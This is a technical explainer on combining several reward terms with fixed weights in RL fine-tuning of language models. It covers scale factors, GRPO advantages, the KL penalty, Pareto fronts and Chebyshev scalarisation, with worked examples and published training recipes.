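# Combining several rewards with fixed weights in RL fine-tuning, and putting the rewards on a common scale first

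## What is a weighted sum of rewards, and where is it used?

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a program or a second model gives each response a score, called the *reward*, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The optimiser needs one number per response, but developers usually want several things from a response. A common solution is to score each thing separately, multiply each score by a fixed weight and add up the results.

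Suppose developers are training a model to solve school mathematics problems. They want it to give the right answer, put that answer inside a marker where a checking program can find it, and keep the working under 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because long responses cost money. They score each goal 1 for success and 0 for failure, then add 0.8 times the correctness score, 0.1 times the format score and 0.1 times the length score. A correct, well-formatted response of 1,500 tokens earns 1.0. The same response at 2,500 tokens earns 0.9, and a wrong response that meets the format and length requirements earns 0.2.

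The model under training is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. One response sampled from the policy during training is a *rollout*. Each separate score is a *reward term* $r_k$, and the total is

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_K r_K(x,y).$$

Turning several terms into one number is *scalarisation*, and a weighted sum like this one is *linear* scalarisation. The coefficients $w_k$ are the *mixture weights*. Training tries to raise the *expected reward*, which is the average of $R$ over the prompts and over everything the policy might write in reply:

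$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R] = w_1\,\mathbb{E}[r_1] + \dots + w_K\,\mathbb{E}[r_K].$$

The second equality is just the rule that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but it has a consequence that is easy to miss. If the policy gets 60% of problems right, formats 90% of its responses properly and keeps 70% of them under the limit, its expected reward is 0.48 + 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.64, and it makes no difference whether the short responses are also the correct ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of RL training, calls the weighted sum the simplest way to combine rewards and complains about exactly this property. The model in that account could collect points for good behaviour whether or not its answer was correct, and those points were often the easier ones to earn. (Which combinations of averages a set of weights can reach at all, and whether they cover the whole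 Pareto front, the outcomes in which no term can rise without another falling, is a further question.)

### Weights and units

Scoring length as 0 or 1 in the mathematics example was a choice about scale. Suppose the developers had instead subtracted the number of tokens over the limit. The 2,500-token response would then have a length term of −500, and a weight of 0.1 would subtract 50 points from its total, far more than the 0.8 it gets for being correct. Dividing the overshoot by 2,000 before applying the weight would fix this. The divisor makes the length term comparable with the other scores and doesn't reflect how much anyone cares about length.

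So there are really two numbers for each term. The mixture weight $w_k$ records what the designer wants. The *scale factor* $s_k$ is a unit conversion:

$$R = \sum_{k} w_k\, s_k\, r_k .$$

Training uses only the product $w_k s_k$, so people easily lose track of the difference between the weight $w_k$, which expresses a preference, and the scale factor $s_k$, which converts units. When a developer publishes one coefficient per term, that coefficient often combines the two, and a reader cannot separate them.

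Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, set the scale factor and the emphasis for each reward separately. They trained a small model to summarise several documents at once, with one reward for covering the right topics and another for hitting a target length. For each reward, they measured the standard deviation on about 5% of the training set and used its reciprocal as the scale factor. (Such a measurement is called a *calibration pass* when it is done on the *initial policy*, the model just before RL begins.) They then multiplied the scale factors by an emphasis of 2 for topics and 1 for length, and rescaled the results to sum to one. For example, if the standard deviations were 0.05 for the topic reward and 0.25 for the length reward, the scale factors would be 20 and 4, and the emphasis would make them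 40 and 4. The final coefficients would be about 0.91 and 0.09, a ratio of ten to one, even though the designers chose an emphasis of two to one.

In *MAGE* (2026), a training method for language agents, by contrast, the raw sizes of the rewards act as weights. The reward is +10 for a success such as winning a game and −10 for a failure, with a penalty of 0.5 for invalid actions and a length penalty that rises from 0 to 1. The gap between winning and losing is therefore twenty times the largest length penalty. The designers may well have intended this, but it can't be determined from the numbers alone.

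### From a reward to an update

The basic tool for raising expected reward is the policy gradient, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive from the definition of $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make response $y$ more likely. The optimiser samples some rollouts, computes this direction for each, multiplies it by the rollout's reward, averages the results, and moves the parameters a small step along the average.

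In the mathematics example every reward is zero or positive, so this recipe would push up good and bad rollouts alike, only by different amounts. In practice, trainers first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual reward on that prompt, and call the result the *advantage*. The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one and so can't all rise together. A well-chosen baseline also reduces noise in the gradient estimate.

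Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind several of the recipes below, gets its baseline by brute comparison. For each prompt it samples a *group* of $G$ rollouts, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}.$$

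Here is a group of four for one math problem, using the same weights as before. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.403.

| Rollout | Correct (0.8) | Format (0.1) | Under limit (0.1) | $R$ | $R-\mu$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.87 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.45 | −1.12 |

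GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout. Rollout 3 followed the format and stayed within the limit, but its answer was wrong and two other rollouts in its group had correct answers, so the update makes all of its tokens less likely, including the formatting.

Subtracting 0.1 from all four rewards in the table leaves the advantages unchanged, so a penalty of 0.1 for going over the limit is equivalent to a bonus of 0.1 for staying under it. Multiplying all four by ten gives 10, 9, 2 and 1, with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 4.03, and the advantages are again the same. Shen and colleagues describe this as the division removing the reward scale. In practice the removal is not quite exact, because implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero. Changing one weight relative to the others does change the advantages, by an amount that also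 depends on how much that term varies between rollouts in the group.

### The KL penalty as one more term

Many recipes also charge the policy for drifting away from a *reference model*, typically a frozen copy of the initial policy. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

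The divergence is an average over the policy's own rollouts, so it can go inside the same expectation as the rewards. It then becomes another reward term, the negative log-ratio of the two probabilities, with weight $\beta$. A given response's log-ratio changes whenever the policy does, unlike its correctness, which is fixed.

Now multiply every reward by some positive number $c$:

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

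The $c$ in front of the bracket makes the whole objective taller without moving its peak. So multiplying all rewards by $c$ gives the same optimum as leaving them alone and dividing $\beta$ by $c$. (The same optimum, but not automatically the same route there: the gradient is $c$ times as large, and a plain gradient step would need a learning rate $c$ times smaller to match.)

One can also read this off the solution. If the policy could represent any distribution at all, the best one would be

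$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

in which reward and $\beta$ appear only as a ratio. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses this formula with the policy from the preceding iteration as the reference. Apply it to the mathematics example. Take two responses that the reference model considers equally likely and that differ in reward only because one of them stays under the length limit, for which it gets 0.1. At the optimum the short one is more likely by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is 2.7. With $\beta = 0.01$ it is about 22,000. Both values of $\beta$ lie within the range that Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of his course on post-training, gives as typical for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm than GRPO). No real training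 run gets all the way to this optimum, so nobody should expect to observe the 22,000. Still, the weight is 0.1 in both cases.

This assumes that the rewards enter the objective as they are. The version of PPO that Lambert describes subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, before computing advantages. GRPO computes advantages from the task rewards alone, dividing by $\sigma$ as above, and then adds the KL penalty to the loss. The division removes the overall scale of the rewards, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the balance between reward and drift, which only $\beta$ now controls.

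### Recipes in use

Published recipes are usually more complicated than the formula. *Magistral* (2025), the report on French company Mistral's first reasoning model, comes closest to the mathematics example. A response in the wrong format gets 0 and is not graded further. One in the right format gets 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9. A response earns another 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language, and loses up to 0.1 as it nears the maximum length. Mistral's team dropped the KL penalty, reasoning that the policy moves far from the reference under GRPO anyway and that keeping a second model takes extra compute. They also normalised the advantages, over each minibatch rather than each group, so essentially only the proportions between these numbers matter in their recipe.

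Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives a weight of 8/13 to accuracy and 1/13 to a penalty for repeating phrases. The weights don't need to add up to 1, because GRPO, which Microsoft used with groups of eight, cancels any common factor and only the ratio of eight to one matters. Length has no separate weight because the accuracy reward already depends on it. A correct answer scores 1.0 up to 25,600 tokens, after which its score falls towards 0.5. A wrong answer scores close to −1.0 if it is very short and −0.5 from 3,702 tokens on, to encourage more thinking.

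*Kimi k1.5* does have a separate length reward, added to a 0-or-1 correctness reward with a weighting parameter for which the report gives no figure. For each problem the Kimi team look at the shortest and the longest sampled response and compute

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\text{length} - \text{shortest}}{\text{longest} - \text{shortest}}.$$

A correct response receives $\lambda$, and a wrong one receives $\lambda$ or zero, whichever is lower. The formula rescales lengths separately for each problem, so three correct responses of 1,000, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens would get 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5, and so would three of 1,000, 1,005 and 1,020 tokens. The team left the length reward out of the first phase of training because it slowed learning in that phase in preliminary experiments.

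In *Train Long, Think Short*, Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum of correctness, length and format rewards, and compared two settings of the weights. With 0.3 on correctness and 0.6 on length, the model solved 85.37% of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K test set, using 92.3 tokens on average. With the two weights swapped, it solved 87.34% using 93.5 tokens. Before training, it had solved 83.55% using 258.4 tokens. *Train Long, Think Short* concludes that the weights offer a controllable way of trading accuracy against length. That seems to overstate their effect, since a fourfold change in the ratio of the weights raised accuracy by only about two percentage points and average length by about one token. The formula also multiplies each weight by the maximum size of its reward, so weights of 0.3 and 0.6 need not mean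 that length counted twice as much as correctness.

Papers from 2026 still use weighted sums. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) adds an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight, so the total is 0, 1 or 2. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training research agents, uses a weighted sum within a single term, the format reward, which combines four yes-or-no checks with weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward with thirty-four weighted components, whose weights the developers set separately for each run.

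The number 0.1 appears often in these recipes, including three times in *Magistral*. There, a response must earn the 0.1 for format before it can receive the other 0.9, the 0.1 for length is the limit of a sliding scale that may not affect most responses, and the 0.1 for language is a flat bonus. A developer who chooses 0.1 presumably means something by it, perhaps that format matters about a tenth as much as everything else together, but the training may not treat it that way.

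## Which trade-offs can a fixed set of weights reach?

A policy's average scores on two reward terms are the coordinates of a point on a chart. For example, a policy that gets 60% of its mathematics problems right and keeps 70% of its responses under the length limit is at (0.6, 0.7). Training moves this point, but no policy can reach some parts of the chart, such as the corner where every answer is both correct and short. Some reachable points never have the highest weighted total, whatever the weights.

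One point *dominates* another when it is at least as high on every term and higher on at least one. For example, (0.65, 0.7) dominates (0.6, 0.7), so anyone who cared only about these two terms would prefer a policy that achieved the first. The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable points that no other achievable point dominates. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023) point out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* that dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) dominates the other, so both can be on the front.

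The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between any two points in the region. If the points are pins in a board, the hull is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. A point can be on the Pareto front and still lie inside the hull rather than on its edge, in a dent between two of its neighbours. Such a dent is called a concave region of the front.

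All points with the same weighted total $w_1 x + w_2 y = c$ lie on a straight line with slope $-w_1/w_2$. Raising $c$ slides the line up and to the right without tilting it, and the last achievable point it touches has the highest total. That point is never inside a dent in the boundary, because the line always touches a point at one edge of the dent later.

The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their terms at the optimum. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines a weight as the amount that one unit of a term contributes to the total. With 0.8 on correctness and 0.1 on staying under the length limit, one percentage point of correctness therefore adds as much to the total as eight points of length compliance. If the policy could still gain a point of correctness by giving up only five points of compliance, the swap would raise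 the total, so the policy wouldn't be at the optimum yet. At the optimum, no available swap gains a point of correctness for fewer than eight points of compliance, or more than eight points of compliance for one point of correctness. Where the front is smooth, the ratio equals the front's slope at that point.

The ratio of the weights doesn't determine how much of each reward the best policy earns. With a ratio of eight to one, 95% of responses might end up under the length limit if shortening responses reduces accuracy only slightly, or 20% if it reduces accuracy a lot. Where the front has a sharp corner, a developer can change the weights quite a bit without changing the best policy, because lines with many different slopes touch the front at that same point. This might explain why a fourfold change in the ratio of the weights barely changed accuracy or length in *Train Long, Think Short*,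 though an optimiser that stopped well short of the optimum could produce the same pattern.

### Three responses

Suppose a user asks for help with something slightly risky, and the policy has three possible responses. Response A complies in full and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for caution. Response B refuses and scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for caution. Response C gives a guarded, partial answer and scores 0.4 on both.

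If the weights add up to 1, A's total is $w_1$, B's is $w_2$, and C's is 0.4 whatever the weights are. At least one of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is 0.5 or more, so C never has the highest total, even though neither A nor B dominates it.

A policy that flips a coin between A and B averages (0.5, 0.5), which does dominate C. On average, it is more helpful and more cautious than the policy that always gives the guarded answer. But half of its users get full compliance with no caution, and the other half get a refusal.

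Whether that is acceptable depends on what the developer values. A developer who judges an outcome by the lower of its two scores could compute each score's average over the policy's responses and take the lower average, or take the lower score for each response and average those.

| Policy | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
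| A or B, by coin flip | 0.5 | 0 |

Researchers call the middle column the *scalarised expected return* and the right-hand column the *expected scalarised return*. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) distinguishes utility over many runs from utility within each episode. Felten and colleagues give the examples of investment, where the average return matters, and cancer detection, where every case matters.

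For a weighted sum, the two orders of calculation give the same answer, so a developer who uses one is optimizing only the averages, perhaps without realizing it. A developer who cares about each response has to score each one with something other than a weighted sum. Training on the minimum, for example, would give C a reward of 0.4 and A and B a reward of 0. *Magistral* uses a conditional reward for a similar purpose, giving zero to any badly formatted response. This approach is harder when rewards arrive step by step, because the scores no longer add up over time and, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, the best policy can depend on the rewards collected so far. A language model that receives all its scores at the end of a response mostly avoids this problem.

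### The classical objection, and the reply

Weighted sums are usually criticised for missing policies where the Pareto front curves inward. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that scalarisation is fundamentally limited as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies, and that systems should instead produce a set of solutions approximating the front. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, lists three problems that can arise in practice: behaviour that doesn't suit the stated preference, balanced solutions that are never found, and small changes in the weights that cause huge changes in the policy. The three responses show all these problems on a small scale. At $w_1 = 0.49$ the best policy always refuses, at 0.51 it always complies, and no setting produces the guarded answer.

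The dents disappear once a policy can act at random. If a language model writes one response to one prompt and can assign any probabilities to the possible responses, its average scores are probability-weighted averages of the responses' scores. The achievable averages fill the convex hull of those scores exactly. For any response in a dent, some mixture of the neighbouring responses therefore has better average scores.

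The same holds for problems with many steps, where an agent picks an action in each state and later rewards are discounted by a constant factor. An agent could flip a coin at the start and follow one of two policies to the end, and the averages would mix just as before. A policy that looks only at the current state, called a *stationary* policy, can get the same averages without remembering the coin flip. This is because average reward depends only on how often, with discounting, the agent takes each action in each state. A stationary policy that picks actions in each state in proportion to the coin-flipping agent's discounted frequencies reproduces those frequencies, and so gets the same averages.

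In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) studied convexity and stationarity, noting that researchers had proposed many algorithms but done little recent work on the basic properties of the spaces those algorithms search. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) relies on the result that stationary policies can achieve everything other policies can. It describes the achievable averages as a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and places the Pareto front on its boundary.

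*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* concludes that Pareto optimality, despite its popularity, is necessary in only one problem setting. By elimination, that must be the setting where preferences are non-linear and the policy has to be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. If either condition fails, the convex hull is enough. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, for a concave measure of fairness between objectives, searching only deterministic policies is insufficient because randomized policies can reach outcomes that no deterministic policy can.

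### What the reply leaves standing

Each user still receives a single response, so the coin-flipping policy is no better for someone who wanted the guarded answer. Running the model at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely next token, removes the mixture altogether. The argument also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, but the averages that one neural network can reach may not form a convex set.

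Even if only average rewards matter, training with fixed weights may not find the desired mixture. With equal weights, always choosing A, always choosing B and every mixture of the two have a total of exactly 0.5, and they all lie on a flat segment of the front. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* describes the optimal policies for such a weight vector as everything in the hull of two endpoint policies. Weights can therefore lead training to the segment, but the total is no higher in its middle than at its ends.

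Training on many prompts makes this less severe. If a second prompt has two responses with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), its best response changes at $w_1 = 1/3$ instead of 1/2. For any $w_1$ between those values, the best policy refuses on the first prompt and complies on the second, so its average rewards are (0.5, 0.5) without randomizing on either prompt. With thousands of prompts that switch at different weights, a small change in the weights changes the best response on only a few of them. The front of the average rewards then looks nearly smooth, though each response can be as lopsided as before.

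### Chebyshev scalarisation and a comparison

The best-known alternative to the weighted sum is *Chebyshev scalarisation*. The designer picks an ideal point $z$, at least as good as anything achievable, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

$$\max_i \; w_i\,|z_i - v_i|,$$

where $v_i$ is the score on term $i$. With $z = (1, 1)$ and equal weights, A and B each have a largest shortfall of 0.5, and C has 0.3, so C wins. The coin-flipping policy beats C again if $v$ stands for averages, with 0.25, and loses to it if the formula applies to each response separately.

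Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared the two methods on Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine loses one point per step and finds more valuable treasure further out. Their version had a concave front of ten solutions. They trained each method with 11 weight settings and averaged the results over ten trials. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and tracks the set of undominated outcomes for each action.

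| Method | Solutions found (of 10) | Hypervolume (true front: 801.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

*Hypervolume* is the area that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed bad point. The linear method covered 97% of this area with only the nearest and the farthest treasure, so a set of solutions can have a high hypervolume despite large gaps between them.

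Those two solutions had discounted treasure and time values of (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64). The extra solution that the Chebyshev method typically found was (1.96, −4.095). A submarine that went for the farthest treasure on about 41% of its dives and the nearest on the rest would have the same average time penalty of 4.095, but an average treasure of about 8.1 instead of 1.96. The linear method's two solutions are therefore more useful than the eight it missed if only averages matter, but not if the result of each dive matters.

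The linear method did better than Chebyshev in Four-Room, a larger game with three objectives and an unknown Pareto front. Shah and Jeewa trained with 64 weight settings, and the linear method reached a hypervolume of 71.38, compared with 49 for Chebyshev. It also found more solutions, 12 against 9 in their table and 14 against 11 in their text. Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle the number of states and actions.

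A smoothed version of Chebyshev solves the flat-segment problem. It replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a close approximation without kinks. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, with positive weights, all solutions for a given weight vector have the same average for each reward. Roughly, if two solutions had different averages, a stochastic policy could reach the midpoint between them, and the function's curvature would make the midpoint better than either. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the smoothed function to approximate non-convex fronts in a simulated city-planning task, and ran the trained policies deterministically.

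Sometimes fixed weights miss a trade-off because of the optimiser, not the shape of the front. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, kept linear weights but clipped each objective's update separately before weighting it, and found broader fronts than earlier methods on standard control benchmarks. They measured that the objectives' gradients opposed each other in 36% to 53% of training steps, and that adding the advantages together early removed 60% to 65% of their combined size. Some of that cancellation is intended, since a change that helps one term and hurts another equally shouldn't count as progress. But the broader fronts suggest that a missing trade-off doesn't prove there is a dent in the front.

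### The optimum with a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes the picture, because it gives the optimiser a reason to prefer one mixture to another. The formula for the best policy, which *Kimi k1.5* uses, takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Define a candidate policy and its normalising constant:

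$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substitute this into the objective, and the reference policy cancels:

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. With a weighted sum of rewards, the $R$ in the exponent of $\pi^*$ is $\sum_i w_i r_i$.

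Return to the three responses, with a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 0.1$. At equal weights the exponentials are $e^5$, $e^5$ and $e^4$, so A and B each get 42% and C gets 16%. Now raise $w_1$ to 0.6 and lower $w_2$ to 0.4. The exponentials become $e^6$, $e^4$ and $e^4$, and A jumps to 79%. How far it jumps depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | A at $w_1 = 0.5$ | A at $w_1 = 0.6$ | C at $w_1 = 0.5$ |
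|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 38% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 79% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 50% | nearly 100% | 0.002% |

When the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is large, changing the weights hardly changes the policy. When $\beta$ is small, a slight change in the weights can switch the policy from favoring one reward to favoring another, almost as abruptly as with no penalty. The weights still determine how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another, but now only between policies that are equally far from the reference policy.

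C can even become the most probable response if the reference policy gives it a high enough probability. If the reference gives C 60% and the others 20% each, then with equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives C about 36% and the others 32% each. A and B have higher combined rewards, so C leads only because it started with a higher probability.

### Do trained models follow the formula?

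The exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product of policies. Suppose $\pi_1$ is the optimum for $r_1$ alone and $\pi_2$ the optimum for $r_2$ alone, with the same reference and the same $\beta$. Then the optimum for the weighted sum is

$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{w_1}\left(\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{w_2}.$$

One could therefore train one model per reward, then try different weights without further training. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) credit two earlier methods with using this rule during generation: MOD, which combines models trained on different objectives, and DeRa, which strengthens or weakens the KL penalty of a single model. They also test the rule directly against models they trained on weighted sums.

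In a mathematics experiment, one copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained only to be correct and another only to be brief. Three more copies were trained on weighted sums of the two rewards, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.2 and 0.8. Combining the two specialists predicted each of these three models' accuracy to within 1.3 percentage points and average length to within 15 tokens. Predictions from the better single specialist were off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

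Hamidieh and colleagues had to adjust that prediction by multiplying the combined change by a strength factor, which they calculated from the reference model's responses without looking at the trained result. The cleanest test without the factor used PPO, with learned reward models as the rewards and the KL penalty inside the reward. In that test, the product rule recovered 78% to 108% of the reward gain from actual training, and the policy it predicted was closer to the trained policy than the reference model was on all 11 weighted sums.

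Ordinary GRPO departs from the formula in a predictable way. If four unrelated rewards have the same spread, giving each a weight of 1/4 produces a total with half that spread. Under the formula, the policy should then move about half as far as it would for one reward with a weight of 1. But GRPO divides the total by its spread, which cancels the halving. Hamidieh and colleagues tested 32 mixtures of up to 16 simple text properties, such as readability and vocabulary diversity. Without the strength factor, the rule predicted too small a change. With it, the combined policy was closer to the trained policy than the reference was in all 32 cases. For models trained by DPO (direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses), that was true in only 13 of 32, even though the rewards matched fairly well.

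So the ratios between the weights have roughly the effect that the formula predicts, at least in small models after short training runs, but the absolute size of the weights may have no effect. The test is also more lenient than it looks, because it checks whether the changes from separate training runs add up, and they could add up even if none of the runs came near its optimum.

One of the experiments hints at that gap. Hamidieh and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another, worth 1 or 0, for thinking in at most 168 words. They tried weights of 0.25, 1, 2.263 and 4 on the second reward. At weights of 1 and above, the trained models nearly always met the limit, so raising the weight further could make little difference. The product rule, used without the strength factor, kept predicting shorter thinking as the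 weight rose, and at the two largest weights it predicted shorter thinking than the trained models showed. This is probably because the brevity specialist had learned to prefer short thinking in general, although the reward only required it to stay within 168 words, and a weight of 4 multiplied that preference by four.

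## What does a weight do inside a policy update?

At the optimum of a weighted sum of rewards, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one reward term trades off against the other. In practice, training moves toward that optimum in small steps and usually stops before reaching it. A reward term's influence on each step depends on its weight and on how much the term varies among the policy's current responses, and this variation can easily matter more than the weight.

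### The gradient as a covariance

Take a single prompt, and write $d(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. The policy gradient, in the standard form found in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, is the average of reward times direction. For a weighted sum it splits into one piece per term:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}[R\,d] = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}[r_k\,d].$$

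The directions themselves average to zero, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

So subtracting $\mathbb{E}[r_k]\,\mathbb{E}[d]$ from each piece changes nothing, and what remains is the definition of a covariance:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, d).$$

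With many prompts, the gradient is the average of this expression over them.

A reward term's mean doesn't affect the gradient. If every response to a prompt gets the format reward, a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the expected reward and nothing to the gradient. A term that averages 0.95 has no more effect on the update than one that averages 0.05, if they vary equally and in the same way across responses.

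To see what does matter, pick one direction $u$ in parameter space and look at the slope of $J$ along it. Term $k$ contributes

$$w_k \cdot \sigma_k \cdot \mathrm{SD}(d \cdot u) \cdot \mathrm{Corr}(r_k,\, d \cdot u),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the term's spread, meaning its standard deviation across responses to the prompt. The first two factors are the weight and the spread. The last two describe how well a move along $u$ can change the term.

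A very small policy makes this concrete. Suppose correctness and format are independent, and each depends on its own parameter, a logit (the logarithm of the odds of success). Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use a policy of this kind for a single right-or-wrong reward. If the success rate is $p$, the covariance between the reward and the direction is $p(1-p)$, the square of the spread. The spread enters twice because a success rate close to 0 or 1 leaves little variation in the reward and also hardly moves when the logit changes. With weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.1 on format, the pulls on the two logits are:

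| Correct | Formatted | Pull on correctness | Pull on format | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.200 | 0.025 | 8 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.200 | 0.002 | 102 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.6 |

The designer's eight-to-one preference is the same in each row, but on a very hard problem the update pushes the policy more strongly towards good formatting than towards the right answer.

This is consistent with the exchange rate at the optimum. The covariance formula gives the exact gradient of the weighted sum, and at the sum's maximum the gradients of the weighted terms sum to zero. Spread affects which terms move first, and therefore where a run ends up if it stops early.

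A term can also have a large spread that the policy cannot affect. If a judge model adds a random number to every grade, the spread rises, but the random part has no covariance with $d$ and adds nothing to the expected gradient. It does make gradient estimates from a few rollouts noisier. Weight times spread is therefore an upper bound on a term's pull. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this bound for a single reward, where the gradient's length is at most the reward's standard deviation times the root-mean-square length of $d$.

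### Which term decides the advantage

GRPO updates the policy with the advantage $A = (R-\mu)/\sigma$ instead of the raw total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, asked how closely that advantage follows each reward. Their Theorem 1, for rewards that they simply add up, becomes the following when the weights are written in:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{w_k\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_k}.$$

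Since $A$ is the total reward $R$ shifted and divided by $\sigma$, it has a standard deviation of 1, and its covariance with $r_k$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R)/\sigma$. Expanding $R$ into its terms and dividing by $\sigma_k$ proves the formula. The theorem assumes a very large group. In a group of eight, the same formula holds with the group's own variances and covariances, which fluctuate from group to group.

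If the terms are uncorrelated, the sum in the numerator vanishes and the correlation is just the term's share of the total spread:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}.$$

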